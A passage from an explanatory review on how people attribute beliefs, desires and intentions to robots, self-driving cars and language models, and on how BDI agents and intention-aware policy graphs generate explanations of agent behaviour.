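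However, the link between teleology and quality is a correlation, and the same people gave both ratings, so a rater who liked an explanation may have scored it generously on everything. The question about teleology also left out beliefs. In the scene with the ball, a natural explanation is that the car braked because it took the ball as a sign that a child might follow. That explanation mentions something like a belief, but we cannot tell from the study whether raters valued this part of it. The results therefore support explaining a car by its goals more than they support explaining it by beliefs and desires together.

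Calling the car self-driving made no detectable difference to how teleological or how good the explanations seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues infer that people are as happy with teleological explanations of a machine as of a human driver. But they varied the description only for the people who wrote the explanations, and described the car as self-driving to every rater in the questions about quality. We can conclude that people write similar explanations for the two kinds of car, but not that readers find teleological explanations equally acceptable for both.

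The study's main limitation is that it measured how much people liked explanations, which does not show whether they could use them to make predictions. Participants did not have to say what the blue car would do next, and Gyevnar and colleagues say it remains an open question whether teleological explanations would help with that. Nobody could check the explanations against the car's real reasons either, because the car was an animation.

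This second gap is common. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) examined eight studies of theory of mind between humans and robots, most of them about robots that model their users. None of the eight checked whether the explanations people received matched the robot's internal reasoning.

### When people attribute the wrong beliefs

People who readily attribute beliefs to a machine may still attribute the wrong ones. One way to check is to give adults the Sally–Anne test, a false-belief task, with a robot in Sally's place. Most adults would find the task trivially easy with a human character, but *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that some get it wrong with a robot.

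These adults are unlikely to have lost a skill that most children have by the age of six. They may have been unsure what the robot could perceive, and expected it to know that somebody had moved the object. This answer fails the test, but it would be correct for a robot with a camera in the ceiling. The study's abstract also stresses people's uncertainty about the minds and behaviour of robots. The adults' difficulty may therefore lie in working out what the robot could have learned, a step that comes before any prediction in Dennett's recipe.

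Other people attribute too much to machines. A first-order belief is about the world, such as that the ball is under the red cup, and a second-order belief is about somebody's mental states, such as that a person is trying to trick me. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 participants watched a video of a human trying to deceive Pepper, a humanoid robot. The human distracted Pepper and moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looked away.

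About 19% of the participants explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf consider this a mistake, since robots of this kind arguably act on beliefs about their surroundings and have no working theory of mind. If they are right, these participants would make bad predictions. They might expect Pepper to be suspicious the next time the same person approached the cups, when it would be as easy to fool as before.

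In a later negotiation over how to divide resources, participants who thought Pepper knew about the deception were less willing to accept offers from it that they considered unfair. Perhaps they saw these offers as deliberately unfair. They might also have been more suspicious to begin with, which would explain both their reading of the video and their reluctance to accept the offers.

Thellman and de Graaf think robots should help people correct such errors, but doubt the usual methods can do this. Most current work on explainable robots relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They argue that this approach is better suited to correcting mistakes about what a robot wants or knows about its surroundings than mistakes about what it thinks about other minds.

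### Saying it and meaning it

None of these experiments settles whether people believe that machines have minds. Suppose that Maria says her robot vacuum cleaner thinks the rug is a wall. She could mean any of several things:

- She believes that the vacuum cleaner literally has this belief.
- She is an engineer, and this is her shorthand for a state of its software that makes it treat the edge of the rug as an obstacle.
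- She is playing a game with her daughter in which the vacuum cleaner is a confused pet.
- She has no opinion about whether it has beliefs, but finds that talking this way helps her predict where it will turn round.

Maria would choose the same sentence on a questionnaire in all four cases. Researchers disagree about which cases count as attributing a belief. If attributing a belief to a machine means believing that the machine has it, only the first case counts. Many researchers use "attribute" more loosely and would include the last case too. Defenders of interpreting AI agents through beliefs and desires need only the last case, because they recommend these terms for their usefulness.

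As with Dennett's chess computer, the prediction will be the same whichever of these Maria means. The difference still matters to researchers, because people who take an attribution literally may infer more from it. If Maria thinks the vacuum cleaner literally has beliefs, she may also expect it to learn from its mistake or to resent being switched off, while the engineer will expect only what the software allows.

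Some evidence suggests that people respond to a machine differently depending on what they believe is behind its behaviour. Wykowska describes experiments in which a face on a screen looked to one side before a target appeared. People's attention followed the gaze more strongly when they believed that a human, rather than a program, controlled the eyes. The face's appearance mattered much less. These experiments show that it's risky to assume such beliefs make no difference, but they measured attention, not predictions or explanations, so they don't show that people who take talk of a machine's beliefs and desires literally would explain the machine differently.

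### Language models and trust

More people may be sincere when they attribute mental states to language models than when they attribute them to other machines. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that some users of AI systems are playing when they do this, but that a significant number may be sincere. It warns that users who are wrong about this could trust a system too much or neglect their relationships with other people.

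People can regard a language model as a capable thinker without supposing that it feels much. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and of other beings. The answers formed two groups, which Stone calls thinking and experience. People rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above human adults. They rated it below human adults, infants and animals for experience, but not below robots.

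Descriptions of a model sometimes alter these judgements. Stone found no effect from varying whether a news story described language models in human terms or compared them to computers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. People who watched the companion video attributed mental capacities to the models more strongly than the others did. The two studies differ in more than the medium, since describing something as a companion also suggests a relationship with it. A questionnaire about a model's mind may partly measure what people have recently heard about the model.

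Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that people's trust in a language model depends on what kind of mind they see in it. Participants rated a model's mental capacities and then made decisions that they could revise after getting its advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions and consciousness, tended to take less.

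This makes sense if people want advice from something competent, since having feelings does not make an adviser better informed. But the participants already had their own views of the model, so the study cannot show that changing those views would change how much advice they took. The study also concerned broad capacities, and thinking that a model is intelligent is different from thinking that it believes a particular shop closes at six. A user who thinks the model believes this, and knows that the shop now closes at five, could trust the model less on the specific point where it is wrong.

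People don't necessarily benefit from taking more advice, because the advice may be bad. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which users misjudged what language models could do, treating fluent answers as a sign of understanding even when the models' performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise.

The driving study came closer to measuring well-placed trust. Its raters scored how well each explanation helped them judge when they should and should not trust the car, and explanations that seemed more teleological also scored higher on this measure. But the raters were reporting their own confidence, and nobody tested whether they could tell when the car was safe. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that such explanations could be abused. After a crash, a manufacturer could draw attention away from the people who designed the car by describing what the car wanted and decided.

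## How does a program built from beliefs, desires and intentions explain itself?

A BDI agent uses a fixed procedure to choose each action based on its stored beliefs, desires and intentions. When someone asks why it did something, the program can look up the states that led to the action. People can check the explanation against those states, which they can't do with the animated car.

### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

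Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that intending to do something is not the same as wanting to do it and believing that one can. Someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that they cannot do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for having intentions instead of working out at each moment what would be best. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act. They also have to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own other activities. For example, Bratman's spouse can meet him at the airport only if he has decided when to fly.

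Suppose a man intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He then has to work out how to get to the airport in a way that fits his other plans. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then, so he only has to compare a cab with a bus.

For this to work, intentions have to be fairly stable. In another of his examples, someone chooses the theatre over a piano concert, then finds that the theatre tickets cost more than expected. If they reconsidered, they might now prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time and effort, and other plans may depend on the first one, so it can be reasonable to keep a plan that one would drop on reflection. An explanation of the theatre visit therefore has to mention the earlier decision, since the person's present beliefs and desires might favour the concert.

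*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a design for a program. The program has a library of plans it knows how to carry out, separate from the plans it has adopted. A filter discards options that conflict with the adopted plans, so the program doesn't spend time weighing them. An override lets certain options through anyway and makes the program reconsider the plans they conflict with. The program reconsiders its plans at every surprise if the override is too sensitive, and carries on when it should stop if the override is not sensitive enough.

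### From air traffic to coffee

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) illustrates a working version of this design with a system for managing arrivals at Sydney airport. The system needs stored beliefs because it receives wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so no single reading covers the whole sky. It needs desires because it has several objectives, such as landing a particular flight at 19:00 and using the runway as fully as possible, and may not be able to achieve them all.

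Intentions are meant to help when the wind changes while the system is calculating or carrying out a landing order. Classical decision theory would require a new calculation after every change, while an ordinary program would finish what it had started, whatever happened. The airport's sequencing agent keeps to its landing order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed or that the next one can't arrive on time. It therefore doesn't recalculate after a change in the wind if every aircraft can still meet its schedule.

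The design has four main parts:

- The belief store holds simple facts about the present, such as "Ann is out".
- The goals are the outcomes that the agent is trying to bring about.
- The plan library holds the available plans. Each has a trigger, a condition under which the agent can use it, and a series of actions or smaller goals.
- The intention stack holds the plans that the agent has adopted, with each smaller plan on top of the one it serves.

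Rao and Georgeff point out that a system designed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not store them as separate structures. They recommend storing them separately partly because it helps the system communicate with people, and partly because it should make the system easier to build, maintain and verify.

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues use a smaller example in *Why Bad Coffee?* Jo, an academic visiting another university, can get coffee in three places. The kitchen has a free "coffee-like substance" but requires a staff card. Ann has a good machine in her office, but Jo can use it only if Ann is there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. Jo cares most about quality, then about price and distance.

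Suppose that a robot fetches the coffee for Jo and has the same preferences. One cycle of its program might go like this:

1. The robot receives Jo's request. It already believes that a staff card is available, that it has money, and that Ann is out.
2. The request triggers three plans, one for each source of coffee. The robot rules out Ann's office because the condition for that plan is false.
3. It compares the kitchen with the shop and chooses the shop for its better coffee.
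4. It puts the shop plan on its intention stack. The plan is to go to the shop, pay, and get the coffee.
5. It carries out the first action and goes to the shop.
6. It updates its beliefs to include being at the shop, and checks whether it has achieved any of its goals or can no longer achieve them.

In the next cycle the robot pays without comparing the shop and the kitchen again. If Ann comes back in the meantime, it will still buy the coffee unless its designers programmed it to reconsider when she returns.

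### Building the answer

When Jo asks why the robot went to the shop, the program of Winikoff and colleagues can assemble an answer from a goal tree. This is a diagram with the main goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and individual actions at the bottom. The program finds the action in the tree and looks at the choices that led to it. Each of the three sources of coffee contributes something different to the answer:

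| Source | Condition | Did the robot believe it? | Part of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | It has money | Yes | I had money |
| Ann's office | Ann is there | No | Ann was not in her office |
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Yes | I prefer the shop's coffee to the kitchen's |

The last part is a valuing, which expresses a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. Malle counts valuings as a third kind of reason, alongside beliefs and desires. The program can also add the desire to get coffee from the shop. It leaves out the more general desire for coffee because Jo would learn less from it. If Jo asks why the robot paid, the program can add that the robot had to pay to get the coffee, which links paying to a later action.

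Plans sometimes fail. If Ann was in when the robot set out for her office but left before it arrived, the robot would try the shop instead. Its explanation would then include its failed attempt to get coffee from Ann's machine.

The robot may also have acted on a false belief, if Ann was in her office all along with the door closed. By the time Jo asks, the robot may have discovered its mistake, so the program can't rely on its current beliefs to explain its earlier actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the usual solution, which is to log the agent's mental states and actions and select the relevant beliefs and goals from the log.

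A complete answer can be tedious. In Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, the agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation for getting the card has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

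But someone who asks why the agent got its own card *instead of a colleague's* only needs to hear that it had one and preferred to use it. The other four parts of the explanation would be the same whichever card it used, and Winikoff's program removes such parts. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, full explanations grew with the number of relevant factors, while the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one had more than ten parts.

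Sometimes the person asking doesn't know which part they are missing. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, let the person and the program compare their accounts of which beliefs, plans and outside events led to the action. The two sides reveal their accounts gradually to find where they differ. Jo might learn that the robot had never received the message that Ann was back.

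### What people made of the explanations

Winikoff and colleagues first tested their explanations on 109 people recruited online. Each person read about the coffee example, learned where the agent had got its coffee, and ranked five explanations. When the agent had used Ann's machine, the explanations were along these lines:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Valuing and belief | This was the best coffee available, and I had no money |
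| General valuing | This was the best coffee available |
| Specific valuing | It was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in |
| Desire and belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in |

People preferred the first and third types of explanation to the rest. The type that gave a general valuing usually came last, except among people whose agent had gone to the shop, which had the best coffee.

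*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) repeated the exercise with 74 people and a phone assistant called SAM. SAM buys its user a bus ticket home, although the user normally walks or cycles. The most popular explanation combined beliefs with a valuing, and included the facts that no bicycle was available and that the bus was the fastest option left.

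The researchers estimated that including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about eleven. Including beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and including desires raised them by about 70%. Including links to later actions reduced the odds by about two thirds. But only one of the five explanations contained a link, and it was also the longest, so people may have objected to its length.

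In both studies, explanations that gave only beliefs and desires did poorly, which suggests that beliefs and desires may not be enough to make an agent's decisions clear. A likely reason is that everyone already knew the goal. SAM's user obviously wanted to get home, so mentioning this didn't help explain the bus ticket. The user needed to know why SAM had chosen the bus over walking.

These studies measured which explanations people preferred. Winikoff's 2026 study also compared explanations with no explanation. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Software generated the explanations, and the researchers translated them into English by hand. Winikoff analysed 104 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent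 answers about trust.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. But people preferred contrastive explanations in only two scenarios, preferred full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have thought of tossing it.

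Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex.

Less confidence would be a good result if the system had made a mistake, but Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so the study cannot show whether explanations help people notice when an agent is wrong. It also asked people how well they thought they understood the system, but didn't test whether they did. The explanations may have improved people's understanding in ways these questions missed, but the coffee, bus and pancake studies don't yet provide evidence of this.

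### Someone has to write the plans

According to Agiollo and Omicini's 2025 survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, the agent in most BDI systems chooses among plans that people have written in advance. Writing plans can be easier than conventional programming. Rao and Georgeff report that when developers of an air-combat simulator replaced Fortran rules with plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. But people still have to anticipate the situations the agent will face.

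Handwritten plans also limit what the agent can explain. At Sydney airport, an aircraft could sometimes have arrived on time by flying low at full speed. The designers included only the most fuel-efficient routes in the plan library, so the aircraft's agent never considered that option. It could not have explained why it had not flown low, because the designers' reason for leaving out such routes was not among its beliefs, desires or intentions.

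The explanation is also faithful only if the stored states determined the action. Winikoff's procedure assumes that when several options were open, the agent preferred the one it took. This is right for a program that ranks its options, but if the program picked one at random, the procedure would still report a preference, and the explanation would sound just as sensible. A safer design would store the quality, price and distance of each coffee, and use the same information to choose and to explain.

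Engineers can test the coffee robot's explanation by changing a belief it mentions. If the robot says it went to the shop partly because it believed it had money, they can remove that belief and run the program again. If Ann is still out, the robot should now go to the kitchen.

### When a neural network supplies the beliefs or plans

Researchers increasingly combine BDI agents with machine learning, and Agiollo and Omicini say that dozens of new designs appear every year. Learned components can handle tasks that are hard to write as rules, such as recognising objects in an image. How much a learned component affects the agent's explanations depends on which part of the agent it replaces.

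Suppose a neural network classifies a camera image of Ann's office and adds "Ann is out" to the belief store. The rest of the program works as before, so the robot still avoided the office because it believed Ann was out. But if Jo asks why it believed this, the robot can only report that the network classified the image that way. The explanation is faithful but incomplete, because nobody can read the network to find out why it did so.

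A language model could instead write a new plan when none of the existing ones fits. For example, if the shop is closed, the model might suggest asking a colleague for coffee. The robot can still check the plan's conditions and report its goal, but it can't explain on its own why the model suggested this plan over another. It could query the model for a reason, but the answer may not describe what actually produced the suggestion.

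The problem is more serious if the language model also chooses the actions. Many agents built on language models keep a written description of their situation, which the model reads before deciding what to do. Agiollo and Omicini argue that such text is easy to map onto a BDI agent's belief store. But in the coffee robot, a fixed rule connects the belief about Ann to the choice of plan, while a language model may read "Ann is out" and choose the shop for some other reason. To find out, engineers would have to change the sentence and see whether the choice changed too, and a single trial might not be enough.

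Agiollo and Omicini are among the researchers who want to preserve the BDI structure by using generative AI only within particular steps, such as updating beliefs or managing goals. They criticise a trend they call "eliminativism", in which developers treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary because the learned model already performs well. They mainly worry that this makes intelligent systems harder to engineer properly. It also removes the record that lets a BDI agent answer Jo's question.

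## How can intentions be inferred by watching an agent whose workings are hidden?

Outsiders can't look up an opaque agent's intentions, but they can watch what it does. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues introduced intention-aware policy graphs, which use many recorded episodes to estimate what an agent intends at each moment. The observer guesses what the agent might want to do, and a program calculates how likely the agent is to do it. If the probability is high enough, the observer attributes that intention to the agent.

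To infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour, an observer needs records of what the agent did and what happened next, a vocabulary for describing situations, and some guesses. The observer does not need to know about the agent's network, reward function or training.

### From recordings to a graph

Even a small kitchen has a huge number of exact states, since each cook may stand on any free tile, facing any way, with objects on any of the counters. Most of these states occur rarely or never, so an observer who treated them all as different would have almost nothing to count. The first step is therefore to describe each moment with a few predicates, which are simple statements such as "the agent is holding an onion". The simplest description that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use for Overcooked covers:

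- what the agent is holding;
- whether each pot is empty, partly filled, cooking or finished;
- which action would bring the agent closer to each item it might need.

Richer descriptions add what the other cook is holding, where the other cook is, or both.

Moments with the same description count as the same state. Suppose the agent was in state s 200 times, and that on 50 of these occasions it took action a and ended up in state s′. The estimate of P(s′, a | s), the probability of doing a and landing in s′, is then 50/200, or 0.25. A policy graph has the simplified states as its nodes and these probabilities on its edges. Each probability combines the agent's choice with the world's response:

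P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s)

The world here includes the other cook.

Researchers used policy graphs before anyone added intentions to them. With Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah's 2017 version, the explanation for a robot's move north might be that it moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. That may be accurate, but it leaves out the robot's purpose.

A graph with too few predicates lumps together situations in which the agent behaves differently, while one with too many is hard to read and has states so rare that their probabilities are based on a handful of observations. One way to check a graph is to build a surrogate, an agent that picks its actions using the graph's probabilities, and see how well it plays. In one kitchen, replacing a trained agent with its surrogate lowered the pair's score by about 20 points from its usual 395. Replacing a different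 agent in the same kitchen lowered that pair's score from 108 to zero. The second agent's graph had evidently left out something important, and adding the other cook's position brought the score back to its original level.

The description that makes an agent's actions most predictable can omit distinctions that matter to its goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent at a traffic light that is almost always red or yellow. The agent gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. One description separates green from the other two colours, while another separates red and groups green with yellow. The second makes the agent's actions more predictable on average because green is so rare, but it doesn't show when the agent can get a reward. To know which distinctions matter, the observer needs some idea of the agent's goal.

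### Desires as hypotheses

The method defines a desire d as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of states and a_d is the action that the agent would want to perform in them. For Overcooked, the researchers guessed these desires:

| Desire | States | Action |
|---|---|---|
| To start cooking | The agent holds an onion and faces an empty pot | Interact |
| To cook | The agent holds an onion and faces a partly filled pot | Interact |
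| To serve | The agent holds soup and faces the service counter | Interact |

The game gives points only for delivered soup, so the first two guesses go beyond what the agents' score rewards.

An observer can check a guess about an agent's desire straight away by calculating how often the agent is in one of the listed states and how often it then performs the action. If an agent regularly faces the service counter holding soup but never hands it over, the guess that it wants to serve the soup was wrong. Some guesses failed this way for particular agents.

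However, this check covers very little of the agent's behaviour. A cook spends most of its time walking about, fetching things and waiting, when it cannot immediately fulfil any of the three desires. To explain the walking, the observer has to know what it tends to lead to.

### Working backwards

The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from state s, will eventually perform the desired action in one of the desired states. To calculate it, one considers every path p that leads from s to such a state without fulfilling the desire on the way:

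I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

P(p) is the probability of the whole path, which one gets by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

In this example with invented numbers, an agent is carrying an onion, and we suspect that it wants to put the onion in the pot. The agent is in the middle of the kitchen in state A, facing the pot in state B, and stuck behind the other cook in state C.

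- From A, it reaches B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4.
- In B, it puts the onion in the pot with probability 0.9, and otherwise fails for good.
- From C, it gets back to A with probability 0.5, and otherwise fails for good.

This gives three equations:

I(B) = 0.9

I(A) = 0.6 × I(B) + 0.4 × I(C)

I(C) = 0.5 × I(A)

Putting the first and third into the second gives I(A) = 0.54 + 0.2 × I(A), so I(A) = 0.54 / 0.8 = 0.675. I(C) is half of that, or 0.3375.

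The agent could go back and forth between A and C any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths to add up. The researchers' program therefore starts from the desired action and works backwards. Whenever a state's probability increases, the program multiplies the increase by the probability of each move into that state, and adds the result to the state the move came from. B starts with 0.9, which adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to A. C leads to A half the time, so this adds 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 to C. A leads to C with probability 0.4, so that in turn adds 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.108 to A, and so on. Each trip round the loop adds a fifth as much as the one before, and the program ignores any contribution below a small cutoff, usually 0.0001. It would stop with A at about 0.67496.

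### How likely is likely enough?

A 34% chance that an agent will fill the pot is weak evidence that it intends to. The observer therefore sets a commitment threshold, the lowest value of I_d(s) at which to attribute the intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the observer attributes the intention to fill the pot in A and B but not in C.

Two measures show what a given threshold costs. The attributed intention probability is the share of time in which the observer can attribute an intention. The expected intention probability is the average chance that an attributed intention will be fulfilled. If every episode in our example starts in A and ends with success or failure, the agent spends half its time in A, 30% in B and 20% in C, which gives these results:

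| Threshold | States with an intention | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, B and C | 100% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | A and B | 80% | 76% |
| 0.8 | B | 30% | 90% |

A sceptical observer who raises the threshold gets fewer explanations, but they are more likely to come true.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the first measure interpretability and the second reliability, but both names are slightly too strong. Interpretability counts the moments for which an explanation exists, whether or not it would help anyone, and the researchers have not yet tested the explanations on people. They calculate reliability from the graph's probabilities rather than by counting fulfilled intentions in new episodes, so its accuracy depends on how well the description of the current state captures everything relevant to what happens next.

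That assumption can fail. For example, an agent might walk up and down a corridor and turn round only at the ends. If the predicates leave out its direction, the graph will show an even chance of it turning back in the middle, which it never does.

### What, why and how

Once the graph contains intention values, people can query it. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a cramped kitchen with one pot. The agent is holding a dish and facing the pot, and the soup is ready.

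The question "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose value reaches the threshold of 0.5. The answer is that the agent intends to serve soup, with a value of 0.505, just above the threshold.

"Why would you interact?" returns the desires that the action is expected to advance. The program compares the present intention value with its average value after the action:

Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

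Interacting with the pot raises the intention to serve by 0.08, so the agent does it to serve soup. In the onion example, suppose one move always takes the agent from A to B, and another always takes it from A to C. The first move raises the intention from 0.675 to 0.9, so the desire to fill the pot can explain that move. The second lowers the intention to 0.3375, so this desire does not explain the second move.

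An action that lowers an intention on average may still have some chance of raising it, in which case the program can present the action as a gamble. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare this to entering a lottery to gain money. The comparison fits poorly with their procedure, which considers only desires that have already passed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure would not attribute an intention to get rich to someone who buys a lottery ticket, because the chance of winning is too low.

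When asked "How do you plan to serve the soup?", the program answers that the agent would interact with the pot, go right, go down, and interact with the service counter. At each step, the program picks the possible next state with the highest intention value, however rarely the agent reaches it. The first step raises the value from 0.505 to 0.82, although interacting raises it by only 0.08 on average. The answer is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast. A second version of the question gives a more balanced answer by simulating many futures and sorting them into successes and failures.

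The agent's intention to serve had a surprisingly low value even when it was holding a dish with finished soup in front of it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues looked into why and found that the other cook, who was close to the dishes, often fetched one itself, and the agent often left the serving to it. The agent's intention value thus depended partly on how its partner usually behaved.

People can also ask about two actions and compare the answers, much as Winikoff's program explains why an agent used one staff card instead of another. But this works only for actions the agent has tried. In this state, it had only interacted, moved up or moved down, so the graph contains no information about moving left.

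### Tests in the kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. One pair of agents had learned to play together by reinforcement learning. Another pair was an imitation of a human player and an agent trained to work with it. For comparison, they also paired a trained agent with one that acted at random. The results below all use a threshold of 0.5.

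The best-explained agent worked in a kitchen divided by a counter, on the side with the pots and service counter. The onions and dishes were on the other side. Observers could attribute an intention to this agent 77% of the time, and those intentions had a 91% chance of being fulfilled. Its surrogate lost only about 20 points out of 395, which is another reason to trust its graph.

No intention was ever attributed to its partner on the other side, because the partner could not reach the pots or the service counter, and every desire on the list involved one or the other. Yet the pair could not have made any soup unless the partner passed the ingredients over. The researchers suggest adding desires such as putting an onion or a dish on the counter.

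In the cramped kitchen, one agent in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly delivered soup. Observers could attribute an intention to the delivering agents only about 15% of the time, because these agents seemed idle otherwise. When observers did attribute an intention, the agents were very likely to fulfil it. One of these agents belonged to the pair with the highest score in that kitchen, so a low percentage doesn't mean that an agent plays badly. This agent may have been keeping out of the cook's way, which is sensible in a small space but was not one of the listed desires.

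A third kitchen produced the opposite case. The human imitation and its partner scored a respectable 102 points, but the partner never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the desires. The score alone would not have revealed that the partner had failed to learn the task and that the imitation was completing it alone.

### Learning from the failures

The researchers also plot the intention values over a single episode to find problem stretches, where either no intention reaches the threshold or a strong intention goes unfulfilled. They tried this in the divided kitchen, on the agent trained to work with the human imitation.

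Between steps 40 and 70, the agent seemed to intend to add an onion to both pots, and then it chose one. This apparent double intention was harmless. The route to both pots is the same until the last move, so the observer cannot tell before then which one the agent will choose.

Between steps 200 and 280, the agent had no attributed intention. Both pots held soup, so the only useful thing left to do was serve it. The agent needed a dish for that, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that the agent spent about 80% of its time in this kitchen waiting for its partner to pass it something to work with.

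From step 300 to the end, the agent stood next to the service counter holding soup and did not deliver it. It kept turning and trying to interact with an onion on the counter in front of it. The graph did not include this state because the state had not occurred in any of the episodes used to build the graph. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear so that its partner could pass it dishes, and that it had never before found an onion there while holding soup.

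The graph helped them find these stretches, but they worked out the explanations by looking at what was happening in the kitchen. Their account of the last stretch is a guess. They could test it by starting new episodes in which the agent holds soup and has an onion in front of it, then repeating them without the onion.

New episodes are just as important when observers add a desire to explain a stretch of behaviour that their existing account doesn't cover. An extra desire can raise the share of time explained but never lower it. With enough desires and a low enough threshold, an observer could explain everything an agent does, much as Dennett could explain everything his lectern did. If the new desire is right, it should also explain behaviour the observer hadn't seen when proposing it.

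### Who supplies the desires?

The program can only test desires that the observer lists, so if the observer leaves out the right one, the program gives a poor explanation or none. For instance, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to driving data in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. It explained one car's sudden braking badly because they had not listed avoiding an obstacle as a desire.

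Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have people propose the agent's desires because a program that searched for them by itself might pick up meaningless regularities. The observer would then have to work out why anyone would want those things, whereas observers already understand the desires they propose themselves.

Other methods require the observer to specify less. *GRAIL* (Elhadad and Meneguzzi, 2026) still starts from a list of candidate goals, but it learns from demonstrations how an agent pursues each one. It then checks which goal best fits the first part of a new episode. This helps with systematically biased agents, because the program learns their actual habits instead of assuming that they take the best route. For such agents, it raised a standard accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5.

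Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, do without the list. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would make the observed behaviour sensible. They also allow the agent to switch between several goals within an episode. Their model predicted unseen behaviour better than the alternatives they tested, and it found goals that people could name. People still have to choose the names, and a name can suggest more than the data support, since "wants to serve" and "wants to get rid of the soup" could describe the same pattern.

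### The missing beliefs

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the steps in a "how" answer as what the agent believes will happen, but the probabilities come from what happened in the episodes they observed. The agent may have quite different beliefs about its kitchen, or no beliefs about it at all.

The agent in the earlier case, which has not registered that the pot is full, may keep walking there with an onion. The observer's description includes the full pot, so the chance of adding an onion is low and the intention to cook may drop below the threshold. The walk then counts as unintentional, although it makes sense if the agent believes the pot has room. If the agent often makes this mistake, the graph will show that it tends to walk to full pots, but not why.

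Researchers designed false-belief tasks to detect this problem. The graph describes the actual situation and doesn't separately represent what the agent believes the situation to be. Observers could add a predicate for whether the pot has changed since the agent last faced it, which might distinguish walks based on a mistaken belief from pointless ones. But to choose such predicates well, they would need to know what the agent can perceive and remember, which they may not know if the agent is opaque.

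Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues face the same difficulty with a different measure in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). They note that an agent that intends an outcome must believe its actions are a good way to bring it about. Because they cannot observe the agent's beliefs, they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

### Success is not commitment

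I_d(s) measures the chance of success, which depends on both the agent's commitment to a goal and how easy the goal is. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, acknowledges that the formula mixes the two and proposes comparing I_d(s) with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action with the desire in mind.

The onion example shows why this helps. The agent in A has an intention value of 0.675. If it chooses freely between B and C, it could always go to B and always put the onion in the pot, so its potential intention is 1 and it achieves only 67.5% of that. Now suppose it always heads for the pot, but the other cook gets in its way 40% of the time. Even a perfectly determined agent would then succeed only 75% of the time, because 0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75, and our agent achieves 90% of that. The intention value is the same in both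 cases, but the second agent looks much more committed.

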